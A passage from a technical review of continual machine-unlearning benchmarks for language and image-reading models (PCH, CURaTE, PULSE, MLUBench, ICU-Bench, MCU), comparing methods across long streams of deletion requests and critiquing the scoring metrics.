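For the untouched model, F/F_ref is 2.25, so the formula gives 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the floor raises to zero. For the collapsed model, the ratio is 0, so it also scores 1 − 1 = 0. Forget Degree alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that has forgotten nothing from one that has lost everything, but Retain Utility can. An untouched model scores zero only if its F is at least twice the reference model's. If F_ref were 0.6, the same untouched model would score 0.5.

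The two-sided penalty corrects a fault in benchmarks that treat lower forget accuracy as better without limit. In a long series of requests, however, a collapsing model passes through the target. When F falls to 0.4, Forget Degree is a perfect 1.00, and only Retain Utility shows the collapse.

The scores also combine current and historical forget sets. Suppose that after 300 requests the model has recovered most of the first 60 items, scoring 0.8 on each measure, but scores only 0.3 on the other 240. The average is (60 × 0.8 + 240 × 0.3)/300 = 0.4, so Forget Degree is again 1.00. The score would not show the rebound, even though the people who asked first would have almost no protection.

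Xu and colleagues approximated the intermediate reference models by linear interpolation between the original model and the first reference checkpoint, instead of training one for every stage. A real reference model for request 60 would not have been trained on any of the 60 deleted items, whereas the original model was trained on all of them. Interpolating from the original model could therefore set the target for F too high, which would reward methods that forget too little.

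Xu and colleagues argue that comparisons remain fair because every method is scored against the same approximate target. With a two-sided score, however, an error in that target can still change how the methods rank. Suppose method A has F = 0.36 and method B has F = 0.52. With a target of 0.4, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.70. If interpolation raises the target to 0.5, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.96.

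### How the ranking changes between 60 and 300 requests

Each cell below gives Forget Degree followed by Retain Utility. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, leaving out gradient ascent, which scored zero on both measures at all five tests:

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
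| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

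And these are the results for Qwen3-14B, a larger model:

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
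| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| O3 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| FIT | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.78 |

ALKN, an earlier method for repeated requests, adapts task vectors to each request. FIT skips passages that repeat earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher existing algorithm for each request, and changes only the quarter of the model's layers that matter most for that request.

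On Llama-3-8B, O3 has the highest Forget Degree after 60 requests and FIT has the highest after 300. O3's lead at 60 requests is weak evidence of a real difference. O3 scored 0.93 and FIT 0.90, each with a margin of 0.04. If the margins are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors. At 300 requests the scores are 0.73 and 0.64, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors, which is stronger evidence.

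The leader changes between the first and last tests on only one of the five models that Xu and colleagues used. On the other four, FIT has the highest Forget Degree at both 60 and 300 requests, though ALKN or O3 sometimes leads in between. O3's decline also varies by model, with its Forget Degree falling from 0.87 to 0.64 on a Llama 2 model but only from 0.93 to 0.89 on Yi-6B.

Simpler methods show much larger reversals in ranking. On Qwen3-14B, gradient difference scores 0.87 after 60 requests, compared with 0.69 for NPO with a KL penalty. After 300 requests, gradient difference scores 0.52 and NPO with a KL penalty again scores 0.69. On Llama-3-8B, plain NPO starts ahead of gradient difference and ends well behind it. These two reversals are the clearest evidence in PCH that a short test can give the wrong ranking, and neither involves the method that Xu and colleagues proposed.

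A variant of FIT without the choice between algorithms supports the same conclusion. On Llama-3-8B, its Forget Degree was 0.79 after 60 requests, not far below the full method's 0.90, but only 0.14 after 300 requests.

### Scores that rise again

Gradient difference on Llama-3-8B climbs from 0.01 to 0.55, even though repeated unlearning should not repair a model. One likely reason is that the method also trains on retained data at every request. If the first requests wreck the model, this training can gradually teach it the retained items again and restore its ability to write answers. The rise in Retain Utility from 0.01 to 0.48 fits that explanation, as does the MMLU score of 62.2% after the last request, only about four points below the reference model's. Xu and colleagues measured external utility only at the end, so they have no MMLU score from request 60 to confirm that the model had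 collapsed by then.

Gradient difference does not show this recovery on every model. On the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B, its Forget Degree was 0.02, 0.15, 0.43, 0.08 and 0.24 at the five tests. The best result came at request 180, so a developer who tested only then would have missed the worse results at the other four tests.

Other rises may come from the test. On Qwen3-14B, O3 and FIT both start near 0.9, drop to about 0.75 and return to almost 0.9. The two methods work very differently, so this pattern plausibly has a shared cause, such as the items in the middle of the series or the approximate reference models.

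In most rows the two scores stay close. A method that forgot too little would have a low Forget Degree and a high Retain Utility, like the untouched model in the invented example. NPO on Llama-3-8B instead scores 0.12 and 0.09 at the end, which suggests it damaged performance on both sets. The published tables include no untouched model, so readers cannot check what a method would score at each stage by doing nothing.

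### A benchmark whose designers propose the winning method

Xu and colleagues created the data, the scores and the method that usually ranks first. They chose to change a quarter of the layers after comparing Forget Degree and Retain Utility on Llama-3-8B, the model used for their main result. They used one learning rate throughout, which may suit some methods better than others. A lower rate might have kept gradient ascent from collapsing within 60 requests.

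FIT also outperformed ALKN and O3 on TOFU and MUSE, which makes overfitting to the PCH items less likely. These comparisons still used Forget Degree and Retain Utility, so any bias in those formulas would carry over.

The general tests run after 300 requests are less open to this concern because other groups designed them. With FIT, Llama-3-8B scored 65.6% on MMLU and 57.0% on GSM8K, compared with 66.0% and 58.8% for the reference model. On Qwen3-14B, the MMLU score fell by less than a point, but the GSM8K score fell from 84.8% to 74.3%. ALKN scored slightly higher than FIT on GSM8K with both models. O3, FIT's strongest rival, has no results on these tests because the testing software could not run its detector.

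### CURaTE: a filter tested over ten stages

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) avoids accumulating damage by leaving the model unchanged. Before release, it trains a small second model to convert questions into lists of numbers, placing two wordings of the same question close together and different questions that look alike far apart. To process a deletion request, CURaTE stores the numbers for the forget-set questions. When a user asks something, it finds the closest stored question and returns a refusal if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

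Their longest test uses RETURN, a benchmark of questions about real people with Wikipedia pages. Thirty people ask for deletion, three at each of ten stages. Each person has 20 questions, of which the model should forget ten and keep ten. Half of the questions to keep are available for training, and the rest are only for testing. For TOFU, they removed 20 authors in three stages, in groups of ten, five and five.

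The protocol has two features that PCH lacks. The test uses paraphrased forget questions, since a filter could recognise the stored wording perfectly. It also includes a *near-utility* set of questions that resemble the forget questions but have different answers. For example, the near-utility version of a question about European Union countries with large oil reserves is about countries known for producing wine.

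On RETURN, the methods that change the weights forgot the target facts but lost more and more unrelated knowledge over the ten stages. O3 kept more knowledge but did not forget enough, while CURaTE forgot effectively with almost no loss. The following results are for TOFU on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each cell gives ROUGE-L on the forget set, then on the retain set:

| Method | Stage 1 (10 authors) | Stage 2 (15 in total) | Stage 3 (20 in total) |
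|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.496 / 0.973 | 0.518 / 0.973 | 0.509 / 0.973 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.390 / 0.715 | 0.211 / 0.320 | 0.003 / 0.003 |
| Gradient difference | 0.242 / 0.424 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.072 / 0.874 | 0.031 / 0.796 | 0.065 / 0.815 |
| O3 | 0.128 / 0.338 | 0.070 / 0.093 | 0.083 / 0.093 |
| UniErase | 0.047 / 0.947 | 0.058 / 0.943 | 0.062 / 0.942 |
| CURaTE | 0.046 / 0.969 | 0.055 / 0.969 | 0.043 / 0.961 |

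UniErase edits the model's weights so that forget-set questions trigger a special token, which produces a refusal. It performs almost as well as CURaTE here but works only for facts in a fixed format, such as a person and an attribute.

O3's results in the new test are hard to reconcile with those its developers reported. Gao and colleagues reported that O3 kept 84.9% accuracy on retained TOFU authors after three requests, only 0.9 points below the original model. In the new test, it lost about 90% of its score on retained data. The two experiments differ in request size, metric and question wording. O3's detector may also have mistaken retained authors for forgotten ones, because TOFU's authors are all invented and described in a similar style.

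On the science questions O3 failed in the opposite way. It kept its other knowledge, and its accuracy on the forget questions was between 4.6% and 20.7% across the four stages when they were worded as in the original, but much higher when they were paraphrased. Bae and colleagues ran each experiment only once and were testing a competitor to their own method, so they may have made an error in setting up O3. But PCH's high early scores for O3 do little to show that it forgets paraphrased questions, because PCH does not reword its questions.

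CURaTE's own scores should be read differently from those of methods that change the weights. Its forget score of 0.043 mostly reflects refusals. A reference model would probably score higher because it would attempt an answer and repeat some of the question's words, so CURaTE might do badly by PCH's two-sided standard. But Bae and colleagues aim for a model that withholds the information, and a score near zero fits that goal.

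A filter also avoids the gradual damage that repeated training causes. However, the number of wrongly refused questions can grow, because each new entry in the list could match a question that should be answered. On three of the benchmarks, the share of refusals that were correct fell slightly, from 93.7% at the first stage to 91.9% at the last. The drop was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of near-utility questions that invite common misconceptions, where the score was 0.593 at the last stage, compared with 0.701 without the filter.

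Bae and colleagues acknowledge that thirty people are too few to predict how a list of many thousands would perform, but they did measure speed. An approximate search of one million entries took 115 milliseconds. Adding one stage of RETURN requests took 0.04 seconds, while methods that train the model or an adapter took about three to five and a half minutes.

They also adjusted the threshold to each benchmark, using 0.9 for RETURN and the science questions and 0.8 for the other two. A deployed system would not have labelled test questions to set the threshold for every new request. The filter also missed many disguised questions. At a threshold of 0.8, it caught 78% of RETURN questions that used role-play but only 41% of those split into several pieces.

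### Testing whether the first people come back

None of these scores tracks one group of people from its own deletion request through the later ones. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind. Its method, ERUF, finds a pattern in the model's activations characteristic of a person, suppresses it, and trains an adapter to reproduce the resulting behaviour.

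They unlearned five public figures, then five others, and tested both groups at each point. The first measure is the *mention rate*, the share of answers that contain the person's name. The second is the probability the model assigns to words associated with the person over the first ten tokens of its answer, whether or not it writes them.

| | Before unlearning | After group 1's request | After group 2's request |
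|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, mention rate | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Group 2, mention rate | 80% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Group 1, probability of associated words | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Group 2, probability of associated words | 9.9 × 10⁻³ | 9.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first group's names did not return after the second request, and Mahmood and colleagues conclude that the method is stable. The model's ability to predict unrelated text also hardly changed between the two requests.

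The full table also contains less favourable results. The first request lowered the second group's mention rate from 80% to 56.7%, before anyone had asked the model to forget those people. For the first group, the probability of associated words rose by two-thirds after the same request, even though the names had disappeared from the answers. That probability was tiny from the start, about 300 times lower than the second group's, so it was a poor measure of what the model knew about the first group.

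A mention rate also misses facts that the model reveals without naming the person. Mahmood and colleagues separately tested ERUF with indirect questions and other attacks, and still recovered information about forgotten people 20.2% of the time, down from 63.9% before unlearning. They did not repeat those attacks after the second request to check whether facts about the first five people had returned.

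## 2025 to 2026: streams of deletion requests for models that read images

A model that reads images can reveal a fact when someone asks about a person by name, or when someone shows it a photograph or document and asks about that. LLaVA, an open model that most of the tests below use, has three main parts: an image encoder that turns a picture into numbers, a projection layer that converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Unlearning can damage any of these parts or the link between image and text, and the damage can build up as requests arrive.

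### PULSE: the same fifty people, together or in five groups

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, trained a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters on data about 100 invented people from an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. Each person has a face image and ten questions, five with the image and five in text alone. The researchers split the people evenly into a forget set and a retain set, then removed the 50 in the forget set from the model either all at once or in five successive groups of ten.

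This control, like MUSE's comparison of one large request with several smaller ones, separates the effect of deleting in sequence from the effect of how much is deleted. Both versions start from the same model and remove the same 50 people, so the size of the forget set cannot explain a difference between them. A difference could still come from the total amount of training, because five operations may involve more weight updates than one. Kawakami and colleagues do not report the number of steps in each version.

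The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after gradient ascent in a single operation. MMBench tests general image understanding, such as recognising objects and reading charts.

| Parts of the model updated | Forget set, with image | Forget set, text only | Retain set, with image | Retain set, text only | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
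| Projection layer and language model | 9.6 | 35.2 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 71.1 |
| Language model only | 24.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 34.4 | 48.8 |

When gradient ascent updated both parts, one operation lowered the MMBench score by only four points. Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO had all lost almost all of their retained accuracy and MMBench score after five operations. The MMBench result is clearer evidence of harm from the sequence, because retained accuracy on image questions had already dropped from 70.0% to 14.8% after one operation and could not fall much further.

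The table also shows why a test needs both image and text questions. With both parts updated, the model answered 9.6% of image questions about forgotten people but 35.2% of text questions. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that the method may have broken the link between a person's face and the facts about them without removing the facts.

PULSE also compares removing knowledge learned in fine-tuning with removing knowledge learned in main training. To test removal of knowledge from main training, the researchers chose 45 celebrities already well represented in LLaVA's knowledge, with 20 in the forget set and 25 in the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set fell in both cases, but removing the invented people reduced the MMBench score by at most about 10% of its original value, while removing the celebrities reduced it by more than 90%. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that main training ties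 a famous person to much of the model's other knowledge, which makes selective removal harder.

That is a large difference, but the two tests differed in more than the origin of the knowledge. One forget set had 50 people and the other had 20. The researchers also mention using adapters for the invented people but don't mention them for the celebrities. If they updated the full weights in the celebrity test, that could account for some of the damage. The result supports doubts about benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts, but does not show how much of the gap comes from where the model learned the facts.

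### MLUBench: a forgetting score that rewards refusals

Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, tested only knowledge from main training. Their benchmark has 127 well-known entities in nine classes, with 5,105 images and 15,414 question-answer pairs. They kept only questions that two LLaVA models had answered correctly. The entities form four successive requests, A to D:

| Request | To forget | To retain |
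|---|---|---|
| A | 15 animals and 5 bodies in the solar system | 12 plants |
| B | 12 buildings, 6 companies and 2 cartoons | 12 other cartoons |
| C | 5 films and 15 people | 13 other films |
| D | 15 people and 2 television series | 13 other television series |

Requests C and D are more realistic than requests to delete dogs or the Moon, which a developer is unlikely to receive. Removing such common concepts may also remove much of the model's knowledge that depends on them.

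Li and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer about a forgotten entity from 0 to 2, because a reference model would require repeating the main training. A clear refusal that reveals nothing scores 2. A partial leak, or a refusal that ends in repetition, scores 1. A correct answer or gibberish scores 0. The total divided by the maximum gives a score between 0 and 1. A separate score on the same scale measures the correctness of answers about retained entities.

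The next table follows request A on a LLaVA model with seven billion parameters. Each cell gives the refusal score, then the retained score.

| Method | After A | After B | After C | After D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.38 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Refusal training | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.69 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.27 |
| LUMoE | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.93 |

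Gradient ascent's score for request A fell from 0.38 to 0.01, probably because the model was producing gibberish rather than rebounding. In most benchmarks, a worse forgetting score means that the model is giving more correct answers, but here a model that correctly names every animal and one that replies "I'm I'm I'm" both score zero. The retained score was also almost zero, and the score on TruthfulQA, a general question set, fell from 0.437 after request A to zero after request D. A model that had recovered its knowledge should have been able to answer some of those questions.

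The score also favours methods that teach the model to refuse. Gradient ascent doesn't train the model to give any particular reply in place of the correct answer. If the model makes up a plausible answer, it gets no credit, although a reference model might do the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness explains some of the low scores for methods that do well under other measures. Refusal training, by contrast, trains the model on the replies that the judge rewards. Its score on request A rose from 0.56 to 0.70 over the sequence, but its retained score fell, which shows that the rise came mostly from the model refusing more questions of every kind.

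LUMoE, Li and colleagues' method, has the same advantage. It trains a separate refusal adapter for each request and leaves the original weights alone. A commercial image-reading model, GLM-4V-Plus, identifies the entity in each question and switches on the matching adapter. Nothing accumulates in the weights, so stable scores are expected. The router's instructions list the benchmark's nine classes and then the entities in the chosen class, which makes routing easier than with open-ended questions from the public. With two smaller open models tested as routers, the retained score for request B dropped from 0.88 to 0.64 for one and 0.73 for the other.

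The scores also varied with the order of requests. Gradient ascent scored 0.93 on request C when that request came first, but 0.19 when it came third. The learning rate was twice as high when C came first, so order is not the only possible cause. Two human graders scored gradient ascent similarly to GPT-4o, the judge, which supports the judge's consistency but not the choice of what to reward.

### Evidence of damage to the link between vision and language

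Li and colleagues argue that repeated unlearning harms image-reading models in a way that text models cannot experience, by disrupting the link between what the model sees and what it knows. To test this, they updated either the language model or the vision components and kept the other part frozen. These are the retained scores for request A:

| Parts updated | Gradient ascent, after A | Gradient ascent, after D | KL penalty, after A | KL penalty, after D |
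|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Vision components only | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Changing only the vision components ruined the answers, even though the language model kept its original weights. A broken link could explain this, but so could damage to the model's ability to process images. Asking text-only questions after a vision-only update would help show whether the knowledge was still accessible through text. The language-only result is weaker evidence, because text models also collapse under repeated gradient ascent.

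Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the average image features and the average text features in another model, Qwen3-VL-4B. After unlearning, this distance grew by 5% to 9% on the four requests. However, they did not compare this with the effect of harmless fine-tuning, which might also increase the distance. The difference between results on image and text questions in PULSE is more direct evidence that unlearning can stop a model from connecting a picture to facts that remain in the model.

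### ICU-Bench: 100 requests with the answers masked

Five requests are few compared with the 300 in PCH, Xu and colleagues' benchmark for text models. Tests of newer methods for image-reading models are still often short. *AIM* (2026) reports a two-step sequence in which the forget set grows from 5% to 10% and then to 15%. Its developers had to build the 15% set themselves because the benchmark's own 15% set did not contain all of its 10% set.

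ICU-Bench, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, has a sequence of 100 deletion requests. Its data describes 1,000 invented people, half with a medical report and half with a labour contract. The documents include diagnoses, medicines, salaries, home addresses and bank accounts. Each request removes seven people, so the full sequence removes 700. Every ten requests form a batch, and each batch has a retain set of 180 people.

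A model can answer a question about a document by reading the page, without remembering anything. Wang and colleagues therefore made several versions of each document:

- the *original*, with every field visible
- *partially masked* versions, each with one private field hidden (eight for a medical report and seven for a contract)
- a *fully masked* version, with all the key private fields hidden

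This gives 9,500 images in total. Each person has 16 questions: five multiple-choice questions on the original document, five on masked documents, five using text alone, and one request to describe the document. The researchers trained the original model only on unmasked documents and kept the masked ones for testing.

If the salary on a contract is hidden and the model still picks the right figure, it probably remembers the contract. But masking does not remove every clue. A medical report with its diagnosis hidden may still show the prescribed medicine, from which a model could infer the illness. Because the people are invented, Wang and colleagues could have trained a reference model to measure how often such inferences succeed, but they don't report one. The right forget accuracy after unlearning is therefore unknown and may be above chance.

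Unmasked documents have the answers printed on the page, so a model that has forgotten the person should still be able to read them out. A low score on questions about these documents suggests that the model refuses to read the document or no longer can. ICU-Bench uses these questions partly as a measure of utility.

The benchmark tests forgetting on the current and historical forget sets after every request. It tests retained accuracy after every batch, also on current and historical sets, and measures external utility with VQAv2. A language model, Qwen3.5-Flash, grades the fluency of written replies from 0 to 2 regardless of correctness, with scores near zero indicating garbled or repetitive text.

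### Two stability scores that a collapsed model can pass

ICU-Bench summarises the sequence with two scores, both based on masked images. Let A₁, A₂, …, A_B be retained accuracy after each of B batches. The average change from one batch to the next would be

[(A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + … + (A_B − A_{B−1})] / (B − 1) = (A_B − A₁) / (B − 1).

The intermediate terms cancel, so a model that lost 30 points and later regained them would show no change. The *Retain Stability Rate* (RSR) avoids this by ignoring the sign of each change:

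RSR = (|A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A_B − A_{B−1}|) / (B − 1).

A lower RSR is better. Multiplying RSR by B − 1 gives the total movement in accuracy, which is at least the difference between the first and last accuracy. Increases in accuracy raise RSR as much as equal decreases do.

*Forgetting Rebound* (FR) is the measure of rebound from the example of the invented patients. If H_b is accuracy on the historical forget set after batch b, then

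FR_b = max(0, H_b − H_{b−1}).

Wang and colleagues average these values over the sequence. Apart from the problem that newly added groups can hide a rebound, RSR and FR share a more basic weakness: both measure change and ignore the level of accuracy. The following invented models, each tested after five batches, show the consequence:

| Model | Retained accuracy (%) | Historical forget accuracy (%) | RSR | FR |
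|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed before the first test, always picks "A" | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Untouched, has forgotten nothing | 88, 88, 88, 88, 88 | 89, 89, 89, 89, 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Successfully unlearned | 86, 84, 86, 83, 85 | 30, 32, 31, 33, 32 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

The only useful model has the worst scores. Its RSR changes are 2, 2, 3 and 2 points, which average 2.25. Its FR rises by 2 points twice and falls twice, which averages 1.00 when the falls count as zero.

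Something similar happened in the real results. The last two columns show the average fluency of replies about forgotten and retained people over 100 requests.

| Method | RSR, 50 requests | RSR, 100 requests | FR, 50 requests | FR, 100 requests | Fluency, forgotten | Fluency, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 9.23 | 6.46 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| KL penalty | 4.72 | 4.20 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 0.37 | 1.84 |
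| MANU | 11.42 | 5.12 | – | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MMUnlearner | 2.62 | 6.82 | 1.95 | 5.45 | 1.80 | 1.83 |

MANU and MMUnlearner were designed for models that read images. MANU switches off neurons strongly associated with the people to be forgotten. MMUnlearner is a form of gradient ascent that protects the model's other abilities by restricting which changes it makes.

MANU's RSR fell from 11.42 at 50 requests to 5.12 at 100 because its retained accuracy had already dropped to about the level of guessing among four options, not because the model had become more stable. Retained accuracy moved by a total of 4 × 11.42 = 45.7 points over the first four intervals and 9 × 5.12 = 46.1 points over all nine, so it hardly moved in the last five. The low FR has the same cause, since a model this damaged cannot regain what it knew.

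This failure shows up in the fluency scores, though averaging makes it look milder. Gradient difference averaged 0.90 for forgotten people, but its score fell from 1.46 in the first batch to 0.13 in the last. With the KL penalty, replies about retained people stayed fluent while replies about forgotten people were mostly garbled. Anyone who noticed the difference could work out whose data the developer had removed.

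### Results at 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100 requests

Each cell below gives forget accuracy followed by retained accuracy on image questions, in per cent. A dash means that the model had collapsed or the training had become unstable. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Requests | None (original model) | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | KL penalty | NPO | MANU | MMUnlearner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
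| 1 | 64.7 / 66.2 | 61.7 / 55.9 | 61.8 / 56.0 | 64.7 / 66.9 | 55.9 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 60.3 | 50.0 / 52.0 |
| 10 | 66.8 / 66.2 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 49.7 / 46.5 | 58.8 / 63.3 | – | 56.0 / 60.3 | 38.9 / 48.2 |
| 20 | 64.4 / 67.1 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 42.7 / 42.1 | 63.2 / 60.9 | – | 54.7 / 57.1 | 40.6 / 51.4 |
| 50 | 67.4 / 68.0 | – | 38.5 / 42.7 | 57.4 / 59.0 | – | 24.4 / 24.1 | 35.7 / 54.0 |
| 100 | 65.8 / 67.2 | – | 34.2 / 41.2 | 46.6 / 53.6 | – | 24.2 / 23.8 | 32.5 / 57.3 |

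And these are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Requests | None (original model) | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | KL penalty | NPO | MANU | MMUnlearner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 / 88.9 | 61.7 / 61.8 | 88.2 / 81.8 | 70.6 / 82.0 | 88.2 / 86.4 | 88.2 / 71.5 | 76.5 / 75.5 |
| 10 | 88.1 / 88.9 | – | 69.3 / 71.6 | 46.6 / 79.3 | – | 71.9 / 71.5 | 45.8 / 67.6 |
| 20 | 87.9 / 88.4 | – | 21.8 / 60.0 | 24.3 / 43.8 | – | 60.0 / 59.8 | 48.5 / 66.1 |
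| 50 | 89.0 / 88.6 | – | 15.2 / 47.8 | 3.8 / 13.8 | – | 23.9 / 25.5 | 39.0 / 46.6 |
| 100 | 89.1 / 88.1 | – | 25.3 / 45.5 | – | – | 21.8 / 25.2 | 33.3 / 42.7 |

The first row of each table is noisy because it covers seven people with about five questions each, so one answer changes the forget score by about three points. Even so, most methods barely affected their first targets. Gradient difference left Qwen2-VL with 88.2% forget accuracy after one request but only 21.8% after 20. Every request was the same size, so much of the later drop probably came from accumulated changes to the model rather than better removal of the people in the latest requests.

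The difference between the two numbers in a cell roughly measures how selective the forgetting was. On LLaVA after 100 requests, MMUnlearner's retained accuracy was 24.8 points higher than its forget accuracy, compared with 7.0 for gradient difference and −0.4 for MANU. On Qwen2-VL, gradient difference had the largest gap, at 20.2 points, but it showed almost no selectivity on text questions, with 66.7% accuracy on forgotten people and 67.5% on retained ones. An evaluation limited to images would not have shown that the facts were still available through text.

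The forget scores cover only the current batch, so each row concerns different people. The rise in gradient difference's score from 15.2% to 25.3% on Qwen2-VL is therefore not evidence of rebound. To look for rebound, Wang and colleagues also tracked the seven people in the first request through all 100 requests. With gradient difference, accuracy on image questions about them gradually fell, while accuracy on text questions fluctuated but stayed high. MMUnlearner and the KL penalty produced falls in accuracy followed by partial recoveries. MMUnlearner's high FR is consistent with this pattern, and its fluent replies make it harder to attribute the changes to a broken model.

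### When retained accuracy and external utility disagree

After 100 requests on LLaVA, MMUnlearner looks clearly better than gradient difference if the developer tests only the benchmark's own people. It has lower forget accuracy and higher retained accuracy. VQAv2, which asks about ordinary photographs, reverses the ranking:

| Method | LLaVA, retained image questions | LLaVA, VQAv2 | Qwen2-VL, retained image questions | Qwen2-VL, VQAv2 |
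|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.2 | 69.3 | 88.1 | 76.8 |
| Gradient difference | 41.2 | 63.6 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| MMUnlearner | 57.3 | 12.1 | 42.7 | 68.0 |
| MANU | 23.8 | 15.8 | 25.2 | 10.3 |

After unlearning with MMUnlearner, LLaVA could still answer most questions about retained medical reports and contracts, but it lost most of its ability to answer other questions. Gradient difference did more harm to knowledge of the retained people but much less to general ability. On Qwen2-VL, the ranking of the two methods reversed on both measures, so these patterns depend on the model as well as the method.

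MMUnlearner's VQAv2 score on LLaVA fell from 67.4% after one request to 61.7% after ten, 58.8% after 20, 53.4% after 50 and 12.1% by the end of the stream. Retained accuracy rose from 48.2% to 57.3% between the tenth request and the hundredth, so a developer who watched only that measure would have concluded that the model was improving.

One possible explanation is repeated training on the same people. At each request, the methods receive the current batch's retain set. The ten retain sets have 1,800 places, but the benchmark has only 1,000 people, so some people must appear in more than one set. A method could keep reinforcing what the model learned from their documents while the model loses abilities that the retain sets do not cover. Repeated training cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient difference trains on the same retained people and did not improve.

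### Merging separate adapters instead of updating one model

In August 2026, a group that includes several of ICU-Bench's designers proposed a method that avoids repeated updates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, call it MCU. For each request, they train a separate adapter on the original model by gradient difference. When a new request arrives, they combine all the adapters so far and apply the result to the original model. If Δₜ is the change in weights from request t's adapter, then

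Mₜ = M₀ + α · merge(Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₜ),

where α sets the strength. Each adapter starts from an undamaged model, unlike the usual sequence, in which Mₜ depends on Mₜ₋₁.

Simply adding the adapters can fail because changes for one request may cancel or exaggerate changes for another. MCU therefore processes them in four steps:

1. It expresses all the adapters in shared coordinates, so that they are comparable.
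2. It keeps the six strongest directions of change in each adapter, which hold about 90% of its total strength on average, and shrinks any coordinate that dominates the rest.
3. It adjusts the directions to reduce conflicts between requests, while preserving changes that reinforce each other.
4. It adds the adjusted changes together to make one adapter.

The results use the same ICU-Bench sequence, with forget accuracy followed by retained accuracy:

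| Model and questions | 10 requests | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, image | 37.3 / 67.6 | 35.3 / 64.5 | 25.3 / 67.4 | 24.4 / 60.6 |
| LLaVA, text | 41.3 / 71.0 | 39.7 / 68.4 | 23.9 / 67.8 | 23.7 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, image | 23.7 / 91.6 | 29.4 / 86.1 | 31.4 / 85.4 | 28.7 / 75.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, text | 34.5 / 80.3 | 33.4 / 73.0 | 36.5 / 70.6 | 30.9 / 75.2 |

After 100 requests with MCU, the gap between retained and forget accuracy on image questions was 36.2 points on LLaVA and 46.9 on Qwen2-VL, well above the gap for any sequential method. MCU also removed the answers to text questions, which gradient difference had mostly failed to do. Merging the first 50 adapters in original, reverse or random order gave the same result, because the merge treats them as an unordered collection.

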